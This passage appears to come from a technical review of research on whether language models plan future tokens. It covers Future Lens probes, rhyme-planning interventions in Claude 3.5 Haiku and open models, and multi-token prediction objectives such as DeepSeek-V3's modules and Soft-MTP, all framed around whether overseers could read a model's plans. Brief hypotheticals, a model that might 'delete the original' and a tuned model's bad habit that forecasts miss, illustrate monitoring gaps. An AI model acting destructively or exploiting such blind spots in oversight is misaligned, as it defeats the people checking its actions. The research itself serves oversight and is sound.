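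The accuracy figures overstate the method's performance for two reasons. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When the readout predicts tokens further ahead, it also receives the tokens in between. For example, it predicts "York" with "New" already in its input, and a language model needs little help to continue "New" with "York". The linear probes didn't receive these tokens, and they beat the word-pair baseline by a smaller margin.

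The readout was also most reliable when the model was confident in its next token, which is when an overseer needs the readout least. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability above 90%, the forecast of the token after that was right 95% of the time. When the probability was below 30%, the forecast was right only 26% of the time. Accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower than average, so such names do not explain the pattern.

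Pal and colleagues looked at most four tokens ahead, including the next one. They also didn't test Future Lens readings by intervening in the original run, so a reading is only a forecast.

### The rhyme study in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic made such an intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

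To inspect the model's computation, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, that re-expresses it as features. A feature is a component that tends to activate for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. Nainani and colleagues report that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

When the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, because "like a starving" leads to an animal and wouldn't fit "habit". The team could also insert a word that didn't fit, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it.

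Suppression is better evidence than insertion here, because suppressing "rabbit" can change the line only if the model was using it. The study also identifies two candidate words that a person can read, one of which the model favors.

Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Training a transcoder for even a modest model also takes days on a top-end GPU. The study didn't analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line, which mattered when other researchers tried to find the same plan in open models.

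### When a small model plans and when it improvises

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign of a plan. Some of the active features represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". These seem to have combined at the end of the line to produce "habit". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them earlier didn't change the words leading up to it.

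So two models can produce equally good rhymes while only one of them plans, and it's impossible to tell which from the text alone. But this result comes from a single prompt, and the test requires suppression to change the very next token, so it would miss a plan that affects only the second half of the line.

They then applied the same test to 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The results for the other 36 were unclear.

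One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is element 1 in Python. The model wrote `sorted(marks`, then a comma, then the instruction to sort by element 1. A feature for "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1", and failed the test. The model wrote the comma because it was going to write "1", which makes this a good example of a plan in ordinary code.

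Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to token 18, the word "find". The prompts open with a fixed introduction, so this position seems to come before the model has read which number it has to find, and so a hidden state there could not contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing a feature for "2" at that point may have disturbed the model in some other way that happened to pass the test.

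Before Google tuned this model to follow instructions, the base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still planned, but sometimes badly. On the tetrahedral task, it was planning both the right formula and a wrong one containing a minus sign, and suppressing the features for the minus sign made it write the right one.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. However, the sample is small, and they had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve. The planning tasks may also just have been harder. Still, an overseer would like to see things like the minus sign, because it was a mistake that the researchers could identify and remove.

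### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that took little enough compute to run on many models. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using ten rhyme families, and had each model write 1,000 couplets per family. When they steered at the last word of the first line, nearly every model used the new rhyme about as often as it had used the original one without steering. The main exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

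Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line. Given only the second line without its final word, all the models chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led to the old one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at around 1 billion parameters.

This result and the seemingly contradictory one for Gemma-2-2B could both hold, because the studies used different tests. Maar and colleagues measured an average tendency over many lines, while Nainani and colleagues required a specific feature to change specific words in one line. A model that improvised most of its lines and planned a few would pass the first test but fail the second on many prompts.

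The same method worked on questions. The answer to a question about a large animal might be "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering toward "whale" at the question mark made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they had written the noun. The models planned only one word ahead here, but the result shows that they don't plan only for rhymes.

In Gemma2 9B, they also looked for the components that carry out the rhyme plan. They replaced the outputs of just two attention heads with the outputs those heads had under steering. In four example couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the lines diverged. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect word choice only at certain positions, usually late in the line. The heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so a readout built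 around them would probably miss other kinds of plan.

### The last word and the line break

Ma and Rui's findings agree with the previous study's more than the two summaries suggest. Their conclusion looks opposite because only one of their fourteen models relied on the line break. The table shows the percentage of completions in which a model took up a new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced every layer's hidden state at one position.

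| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Replacing the last word works in most models. Maar and colleagues found the same when steering at the last word, and their claim that planning is universal depends mainly on those results. At the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found that Gemma3 27B responds there, but they didn't report on Gemma2 9B.

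The type of intervention matters less. Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering and found the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines when they steered at the line break in layers 30 to 40, compared with 63% when they patched the best single layer, layer 33. Steering at the line break still had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The choice may matter more for very small models. A steering vector averages over many lines, and Maar and colleagues also amplified theirs, so steering might affect a model that barely responds to a state copied from one line.

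The studies differ mostly in how they interpret the effect at the last word. Replacing the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" is a lot like editing the prompt. Even a model that never plans would then rhyme with "fear", because it would use the replaced state when it got to the rhyme. So the new rhyme is weak evidence of a plan. Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the middle words, which show that the models prepare for the rhyme before reaching it.

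But their evidence doesn't show where the preparation happens. The state at "fright" may contain only the sound of "fright", and the model may work out "night" partway through the second line. If so, an overseer would learn little more from a readout at "fright" than from the word itself. For most of these models, nobody has found a place before the second line where a person could read the intended word and show that the model depends on it.

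Gemma-3-27B comes closest. Its rhyme depends on the hidden state at the last word of the line up to about layer 30, and on the hidden state at the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the line break with the outputs for a different last word, the completion rhymed with the new word 57% of the time. This is close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer.

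Even there, the line break is not essential. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B still planned its rhymes well when they blocked later positions from attending to only the line break or only the last word. It planned best with both available and failed only when they blocked both. So an overseer who found the rhyme at the line break and erased it there might not stop the model from producing it.

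Probe results alone would have looked much more promising. Ma and Rui compared how well probes could predict the rhyme at the line break and at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3 models, probes did better at the line break at every model size, and the gap rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Yet when the line break was replaced in Gemma-3-12B, none of 100 completions followed the replacement. A new objective that raised the probe score would therefore improve a prediction that ordinary training already makes possible, but it might not change anything else.

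### How planning changes with size

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increases with scale. On simple tasks such as choosing between "a" and "an", the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were less successful than the largest model but had the beginnings of a planning mechanism. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. When they steered the models toward a chosen word in ordinary prose, the models planned for it to some extent, and larger models did so more.

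That last result suggests that a model may be able to prepare for a word when something pushes it to, yet rarely do so otherwise. Maar and colleagues report one small experiment on longer plans in question answering, in which Gemma3 27B seemed to prepare several tokens ahead by making its verb agree with a noun still to come. But most of the well-supported plans in open models concern a single word or rhyme, within the same line of a poem or a few tokens of code.

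Wu and colleagues saw signs of more deliberate preparation in larger models, and Maar and colleagues found stronger planning after instruction tuning. If a new objective appears to produce clearer plans, the model therefore needs to be compared with a next-token model of the same size that had the same data and tuning. Otherwise, next-token training might have produced the same improvement.

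## Multi-token prediction: the loss, the heads and what they forecast

Multi-token prediction adds terms to the next-token loss. At every position, the model predicts the next token and one or more tokens after it, usually through extra output heads. Several large open models are now trained this way. The extra heads output ordinary tokens, so a person can read their forecasts without a probe, but what those forecasts mean depends on how the heads work and what they learn to predict.

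### The loss and one training step

Researchers had tried the idea before, but most later work builds on the version that Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. Let $z_t$ be the trunk's hidden state at position $t$, which depends on the tokens up to and including $x_t$. With $k$ heads, the loss is

$$L_k = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid z_t)$$

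where $p_i$ is the distribution from head $i$, which predicts the token $i$ places ahead. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary next-token loss. Each head has its own transformer layer, and all the heads share the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the training text is "She flew to New York on Monday", each word is one token, and there are three heads. At "to", the targets are "New", "York" and "on". If the heads give these tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the position adds 1.20 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 3.50 to the loss. At "New", the targets are "York", "on" and "Monday".

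One training step goes as follows:

1. The trunk processes the whole text once and produces $z_t$ at every position.
2. The first head makes its predictions, and the program computes their loss and the resulting gradient at each $z_t$.
3. The program frees the memory that this head used and repeats the procedure for the next head, adding its gradients to the earlier ones.
4. The program sends the summed gradients back through the trunk.

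Processing the heads one at a time saves memory, because a list of scores for the whole vocabulary is much larger than a hidden state. The trunk still gets a single update that reflects all the heads.

Multi-token prediction still uses teacher forcing, so the trunk receives the correct text up to each position. But the second head must predict "York" from the hidden state at "to", without "New" in its input. Teacherless training instead hides the whole answer.

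After training, developers can discard the extra heads and generate text with the next-token head alone, or keep them to speed up generation through speculative decoding. The heads draft several tokens at once, and the model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. In the simplest version, the model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the next-token head's prediction. Gloeckle and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model with four heads accepted an average of 2.5 out of 3 drafted tokens on code and ran three times as fast.

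The extra heads don't affect what the model writes in either case, so their output is only a forecast. A bad draft only slows generation.

### The coding results of 2024

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. They kept the total size equal by removing one layer from the trunk for each extra head. The multi-token models therefore used fewer layers than the next-token models when they generated text with the next-token head alone.

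The smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP than a comparable next-token model. Both benchmarks are sets of short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first try after training on 200 billion tokens.

| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval |
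|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

Predicting four tokens at a time worked best on MBPP and HumanEval, though predicting six did better on some harder problems. When the models read and wrote single bytes (roughly letters), predicting eight at a time raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. The gains shrank with more training. After four passes through the data, four-token prediction was still 2.4 points ahead on MBPP but level on HumanEval.

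Results on natural language were mixed. On multiple-choice benchmarks, two-token prediction matched next-token prediction and four-token prediction did slightly worse. Both produced better summaries than next-token prediction. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but did worse after 500 billion.

### Two explanations for the gains

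Gloeckle and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. The first concerns choice points, tokens that determine much of what follows. For example, the choice between "New" and "Los" after "She flew to" largely determines the next word, while the choice between "big" and "large" before "house" doesn't determine what follows.

With two heads, the choice of city makes three predictions hard. Before the city's name appears, the model has to predict "New" from "flew", and both "New" and "York" from "to". The choice between "big" and "large" makes only two predictions hard, because "house" is easy to predict either way. In general, with $k$ heads, a choice point affects $k(k+1)/2$ loss terms and an inconsequential choice affects $k$. With four heads, those counts are 10 and 4, whereas in next-token training each choice affects one term.

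The second explanation makes a similar point with information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how unpredictable $X$ is, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much either token reveals about the other. Next-token prediction has to deal with $H(X)$ at this position. That quantity already includes $I(X;Y)$, along with whatever would still be uncertain about $X$ if $Y$ were known. Two-token prediction adds the entropy of the second token, which includes the shared information again:

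$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

Gloeckle and colleagues drop the last term because it appears again in the loss at the next position. The remaining terms equal the next-token quantity with the shared information counted twice. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, $X$ and $Y$ share one bit, so the choice of city contributes two bits to the loss. If "big" and "large" are equally likely before "house", the choice between them shares no information with the next word, so it still contributes one bit.

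Both arguments show which predictions contribute most to the loss, but the model can learn from a large loss only if it could have predicted better. If nothing in the text before "New" helps predict the city, all three hard predictions will stay hard no matter how long the model trains.

The gains may also come from learning some skills sooner. Another experiment tested small models on children's stories whose characters had invented two-token names. The models had to complete a name that had appeared earlier in the story. Training with two-token prediction made models with up to 30 million parameters much better at this, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that once a model has the relevant features, completing the name becomes an ordinary next-token problem.

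### Why separate heads can forecast impossible text

The loss treats the future tokens as independent of one another given the hidden state. Suppose that after "She flew to", a model is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles". The best possible first head gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each, and the best second head gives "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. Multiplying the two forecasts gives "New Angeles" and "Los York" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each. More training can't fix this, because each head's forecast is already correct for its own position.

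Taking the most probable token from each head can also produce a sequence the model would never write. If the probabilities are 0.4 for "New York", 0.3 for "Los Angeles" and 0.3 for "Los Alamos", the most probable token is "Los" (0.6) for the first head and "York" (0.4) for the second, so the combined forecast is "Los York".

If a model is equally likely to "keep the original" or "delete the copy", and will do nothing else, the separate heads also give "delete the original" a probability of 0.25. An overseer could raise an alarm about an action the model would never take, or miss a real one among the false combinations.

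Generation doesn't suffer, because "New" is already in the input when the next-token head predicts the token after it. A person can also calculate the probability of "York" two tokens ahead without the extra heads, by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by the probability of "York" after it and adding up the results. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, showed that ordinary next-token models can predict several tokens by this kind of calculation, and that larger models do it better. Adding heads to an already trained model worked less well. They found that its hidden layers were strongly specialised for the next token, and that training the heads and trunk together only partly overcame the problem.

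An even simpler method is to let the model generate a few continuations. These show which tokens go together, and generating three or four tokens takes very little compute. Separate heads therefore offer mainly speed for reading that far ahead.

### DeepSeek-V3's sequential modules

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, brought multi-token prediction to a model with 671 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a design in which extra modules work in sequence, and each one receives the correct token that the previous prediction was aiming for. The module at depth $k$ starts by combining two vectors:

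$$h_i'^{\,k} = M_k\,[\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i^{k-1})\,;\ \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Emb}(t_{i+k}))\,]$$

Here $h_i^{k-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous depth, with $h_i^0$ coming from the trunk, and $\mathrm{Emb}(t_{i+k})$ is the embedding of the actual token $k$ places ahead. RMSNorm rescales each vector, and the matrix $M_k$ combines them into one vector. A transformer block then processes the result, and the main model's output head turns it into a prediction for token $t_{i+k+1}$.

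In the travel example, the first module takes the hidden state at "to" together with the word "New" and predicts "York". Because "New" is part of its input, it can't output "New Angeles" by mistake. Its forecast is therefore conditional on "New", and the ordinary next-token head also predicts the likely word after "New" one step later.

With $D$ modules, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} L_k$$

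where $L_k$ is now the loss of the module at depth $k$ alone. DeepSeek-V3 used only one module, so it predicted one token beyond the next. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

DeepSeek also compared smaller models trained with and without a module, and discarded the module before testing. In a model with 228.7 billion parameters, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7% and the school mathematics score from 72.3% to 74.0%, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the comparison doesn't account for the extra training time. DeepSeek suggests in the technical report that the objective may help the model "pre-plan its representations", but benchmark scores can't show whether it does.

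*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek kept the module for drafting, the model accepted 80% to 90% of the module's second-token predictions and generated text 1.8 times as fast.

### Joint prediction from one hidden state

*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) criticises both designs because neither forces the hidden state to contain a coherent forecast. It illustrates the problem for separate heads with a sequence of seven bits. The first four, $x_1$ to $x_4$, are random. The last three repeat $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ if $x_4$ is 1, and flip each of them if $x_4$ is 0.

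After the third bit, each remaining bit taken alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Separate heads can therefore do no better than output 0.5 for each, and the hidden state doesn't need to contain anything about the first three bits. Predicting the remaining bits jointly requires the state to contain all of the first three, because together with $x_4$ they determine the rest.

DeepSeek's modules model how later tokens depend on earlier ones. But their transformer blocks can attend to the hidden states at earlier positions, so the state at the current position need not hold all the information they use.

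Joint prediction, like DeepSeek's design, gives the later predictions the correct intermediate tokens, but it gives them no access to earlier hidden states. By the chain rule, the probability of "New York" is the probability of "New" given the state at "to", times the probability of "York" given that same state and "New". A small attention layer called Fetch computes the second probability. It reads only the hidden state at "to" and the intermediate tokens, so that state must already contain everything else the layer needs from the context. A well-trained model would give "New York" a probability of 0.5 and "New Angeles" a probability of zero.

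Ahn and colleagues tested the idea on path-star graphs. Joint prediction solved graphs with two arms of five nodes, two arms of ten nodes, and five arms of five nodes. Separate heads solved only the smallest graph, and the DeepSeek design also performed poorly. On graphs with seven arms of seven nodes, joint prediction had not reached full accuracy after 20,000 training steps. Frydenlund's results showed that success on this puzzle is weak evidence about planning in general.

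On ordinary text, training a model to predict several tokens jointly made it slightly worse at predicting the next one. A model with 162 million parameters had a next-token loss of 3.062 after ordinary training and 3.119 when it was also trained to predict four further tokens jointly. Ahn and colleagues call this experiment a sanity check and had not tuned the design for language.

Joint prediction avoids impossible combinations of tokens, because a reader can sample a token, feed it to Fetch, and sample the next to get a short continuation that fits together. But some of that continuation may come from Fetch itself. Even a small module can learn that "York" often follows "New", so a correct forecast of "York" doesn't show that the hidden state at "to" held the name of the city. Keeping Fetch small limits this problem but doesn't remove it. The Future Lens results had the same weakness.

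### Use in current models

Frontier developers have mostly followed DeepSeek's sequential design and predict only a few tokens ahead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the DeepSeek-V3 strategy "without modification", so the model learns to predict one token beyond the next. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training with three extra layers that share parameters.

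Z.ai made this choice to improve drafting. DeepSeek-V3 trains one module but uses it to draft two tokens, which makes the second token less reliable. On Z.ai's private prompts, GLM-5 had an accept length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) addresses a related weakness by also training the heads on partly masked contexts, so they can handle incomplete or imperfect input.

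NVIDIA's report *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives an average benchmark gain of about 2.4% from multi-token prediction in a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token. It says the objective encourages models to plan several steps ahead, but its evidence is again benchmark scores. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean open model, compared the two objectives under identical training conditions and found that multi-token prediction did better on some reasoning and recall tasks, while next-token prediction did better on other tasks, including reading comprehension.

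Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, also lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the models that use the objective, and describes three extra tokens as common practice. So the heads in today's models typically forecast one to three tokens past the next one, which is shorter than the second line of a couplet.

Developers may stop using multi-token prediction as a training objective. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that DeepSeek trained without the multi-token module, then gave a separate drafting component, DSpark, trained after the main pre-training. If other developers do the same, they will keep the fast drafts but lose the extra training signal for the trunk.

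### What the extra gradient contains

Teoh showed that the gradient from an ordinary multi-token head is the sum of two others. Suppose a head predicts a token several places ahead with distribution $p$. When the model reaches the position just before that token, its next-token head predicts the same token with distribution $q$, now with all the intermediate words available. Let $x$ be the vector with a 1 for the token that actually appears and 0 for every other, and let $W$ be the output matrix that all the heads share. The gradient at the extra head's hidden state is

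$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x)$$

The term with $p - q$ pulls the extra head toward the model's own next-token prediction. It is the gradient, with $q$ held fixed, of the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training a model to match its own predictions is called self-distillation. Teoh calls the term with $q - x$ the residual. It is the next-token head's error on that token, passed on to the extra head.

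Suppose the extra head gives "York" a probability of 0.5, and the next-token head, having read "New", gives it 0.95. If the word is "York", the extra head's error on it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The pull accounts for 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 of this and the residual for 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so nearly all of the gradient is useful.

Suppose both heads give each day of the week a probability of 1/7 for the last word of "She flew to New York on Monday". Nothing in the text could have improved either prediction, and the pull is zero. The residual is still 1/7 − 1, or about −0.86, which pushes the model toward "Monday". In the next document, a residual of the same size might push it toward "Thursday".

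Some of the residual carries information, because the next-token head may be systematically wrong. The rest is sampling noise that averages to zero. As models improve, the systematic error shrinks but the noise stays. In Teoh's experiments, the residual made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient that reached the trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than the pull's in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. A small step along the pull reduced the next-token loss, while a step along the residual increased it.

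This qualifies the choice-point argument. Extra loss terms on a consequential word can help the model when the context contains clues to that word, but otherwise they mostly add noise.

### Soft-MTP

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the gradient that reaches the extra heads and the trunk. Ordinary training already computes the residual as part of the next-token loss, so subtracting it takes a one-line code change. The shared output matrix still learns from the real text. Otherwise, it could learn to make the heads agree by ignoring the differences between their hidden states.

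Teoh trained models of four sizes on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, and the multi-token models had three sequential modules. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token on held-out text of the same kind, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks, and "MTP" is standard multi-token prediction.

| Model size | Perplexity: next-token | MTP | Soft-MTP | Accuracy (%): next-token | MTP | Soft-MTP |
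|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167M | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
| 332M | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689M | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2B | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

Soft-MTP beat standard multi-token prediction on both measures at every size, and the gap was larger in the two bigger models. After the 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained further on code or mathematics, Soft-MTP beat standard multi-token prediction on seven of eight measures. It solved 43.9% of HumanEval problems within 64 attempts, compared with 40.9% for standard multi-token prediction and 39.0% for next-token training. It also made drafting about 1.5% faster.

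Teoh calls the method a free lunch, which is fair if the alternative is standard multi-token prediction. But compared with next-token training, perplexity on the training distribution was still worse at every model size, and the largest model processed about 21% fewer training tokens per second. Teoh trained all the models on the same number of tokens, so a next-token model given the same amount of compute could have trained on more text.

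### Forecasting the data or the model

The decomposition separates two things that a head can learn to forecast. Standard training teaches the head to predict the text in the training data, while self-distillation teaches it to match the model's own predictions. Only the second target concerns what this model will write.

Early in training, the difference is small because the model has learned from the same text as the head. In Teoh's largest models, Soft-MTP reduced the average KL divergence between the extra heads and the next-token head only from 0.384 to 0.364. Even with Soft-MTP, about a quarter of the probability in a typical forecast was on the wrong tokens, judged against the model's own next-token predictions.

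The difference could grow after pre-training, when developers tune the model to behave differently from its training text. Suppose web authors usually follow "To free up space, I will" with "delete", but a tuned model usually writes "ask". A head that still forecasts web text would predict "delete". It would also fail to predict a bad habit the model had acquired, which is where an overseer most needs the forecast to be about the model. Developers already have a practical reason to keep the heads' forecasts close to the model's output, since drafts save time only when the model accepts them. Teoh reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a separate phase after pre-training that brings the extra heads closer to the model's next-token distribution.

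A head trained by self-distillation on existing text still doesn't purely forecast what the model would write. The next-token head predicts after reading the intermediate words in the training text, which may not be the words the model would have chosen. Suppose the text says "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, but a tuned model writes "Los" 90% of the time. A separate head trained on that text would learn to give "Angeles" a probability of 0.5, although the model would write it about 90% of the time. Training on the model's own output would correct this. Sequential modules avoid the problem by taking the intermediate words as input, but a person has to supply those words before reading the forecast.

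## Why multi-token prediction learns backward search on small graphs

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that training with extra output heads changes how the trunk chooses the next token, even if nobody uses those heads' forecasts. They trained small models with several linear output heads on path-star graphs and other puzzles, then generated answers with the next-token head alone. The multi-token models solved path-star graphs that next-token models could not. For a two-layer model, they could write down how it works. It starts from the goal and follows an edge backward. This is the strongest direct case that a multi-token objective produces an algorithm a person can read.

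### The circuit on a three-node path

Take the graph with arms 3-7-2 and 3-6-0, start 3 and goal 0. Huang and colleagues put the goal before the start, so the prompt has ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Positions 1 to 8 list the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The model has to write 6 and then 0.

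Each layer of the model has one attention head. At every position, it spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and takes the weighted average of what they hold. The model finds 6 in three steps:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it. Position 10 picks up the goal, 0, from position 9. By the same rule, position 4 picks up 6 from position 3.
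2. In the second layer, position 10 looks for the token 0 elsewhere in the prompt. Positions 4 and 9 both hold it, but a learned penalty rules out position 9.
3. Position 10 copies what position 4 picked up in the first layer, which is 6.

Let $Z$ be the matrix of tokens, and let $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$ be the attention weights in the two layers. The next-token head outputs $f_1$ and the extra head outputs $f_2$:

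$$f_1 = S^{(2)}_{10}\,S^{(1)} Z \qquad\qquad f_2 = S^{(1)}_{10}\,Z$$

The subscript 10 selects the weights at the last position. The next-token head depends on both layers, while the extra head, which has to predict 0 from the prompt, depends only on the first layer.

This circuit uses the same vector to forecast and to plan. After the first layer, the vector at position 10 encodes 0, the last token of the answer. The extra head turns that vector into a forecast, and the second layer uses the same vector to choose 6. If someone replaced the 0 in that vector with 2, the second layer would find the edge 7→2 and the model would write 7. But the goal is already in the prompt, so a person learns nothing new by reading it from the vector. The nodes between the first choice and the goal would be more informative, but a three-node path has none.

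### What the first theorem covers

Huang and colleagues' first theorem is that the circuit is a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Once attention puts all its weight on one position, small changes to the parameters no longer shift that weight. They also give explicit parameters with an adjustable strength $\gamma$. With these, the first layer puts a weight of $e^{\gamma}/(e^{\gamma}+t-1)$ on the previous position, where $t$ is the current position. With $\gamma = 10$, the weight is 0.9996 at position 10.

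The theorem has a problem, which concerns the second answer token. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{4} L_{\text{first}} + \tfrac{1}{4} L_{\text{last}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{extra}}$$

$L_{\text{first}}$ is the next-token head's loss on 6, $L_{\text{last}}$ is the same head's loss on 0 when given 6, and $L_{\text{extra}}$ is the extra head's loss on 0. To compute $L_{\text{last}}$, the researchers replace the 3 at position 10 with 6. The circuit reads the goal and finds the goal's edge as before, so it writes 6 again.

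They acknowledge this error but claim that its gradient is negligible. But by their own formula, $L_{\text{last}}$ is roughly $\gamma$, so training could keep reducing it by shrinking $\gamma$. The circuit is therefore stationary only without $L_{\text{last}}$. The circuit explains how the model chooses 6, which is the hard part, but not how it writes the whole path.

### How training finds the circuit

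The second theorem concerns learning. The extra head depends only on the first layer, so its gradient reaches that layer without passing through the second layer, which is untrained at the start. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

The extra head has to output 0. One copy of 0 is always at position 9, while the other can be at the end of any edge in the list. The most reliable strategy is for position 10 to attend one place back, and training strengthens this pattern until it takes nearly all the attention. The proof assumes that attention in the first layer depends only on distance, so position 4 also learns to attend one place back. The model therefore learns to read edges backward as it learns to copy the goal. The second layer then only has to match one 0 with the other, which it can learn from $L_{\text{first}}$ alone.

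The third theorem describes the first layer under next-token loss. At the start of training, the second layer attends equally to all ten positions, so the output is an average of whatever the first layer picked up anywhere. The first layer can raise the probability of 6 only by attending to places where 6 might be. That is never position 9, which holds the goal. Let $w(1)$ be the first layer's preference for looking one place back. Up to a positive factor, its expected gradient is

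$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{first}}}{\partial w(1)}\right] \propto \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{648} > 0$$

The first term comes from position 10, where looking one place back never finds 6, and the second comes from position 9, where it sometimes does. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers $w(1)$, but the circuit works only if $w(1)$ is high.

The second theorem assumes that the first layer is trained on $L_{\text{extra}}$ alone and then frozen before the second layer is trained, whereas real training updates all the weights together. The third theorem covers only the initial gradient of $L_{\text{first}}$. Next-token training also includes $L_{\text{last}}$, whose target is the goal. In the paper's set-up, the goal is still one place back at that point, so $L_{\text{last}}$ rewards the same behavior that $L_{\text{first}}$ discourages. The next-token version of this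 small model failed in practice, but the third theorem doesn't fully explain why.

The proof also relies on the layout of the prompt, which happens to let the model find both the goal and the start of an edge by looking one position back. If the goal were somewhere else, learning to copy it would not teach the model to read edges backward.

### Results on graphs

On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter model trained with two-token prediction on 500,000 examples reached 100% accuracy. Next-token models stayed at 50% no matter how much data they were trained on.

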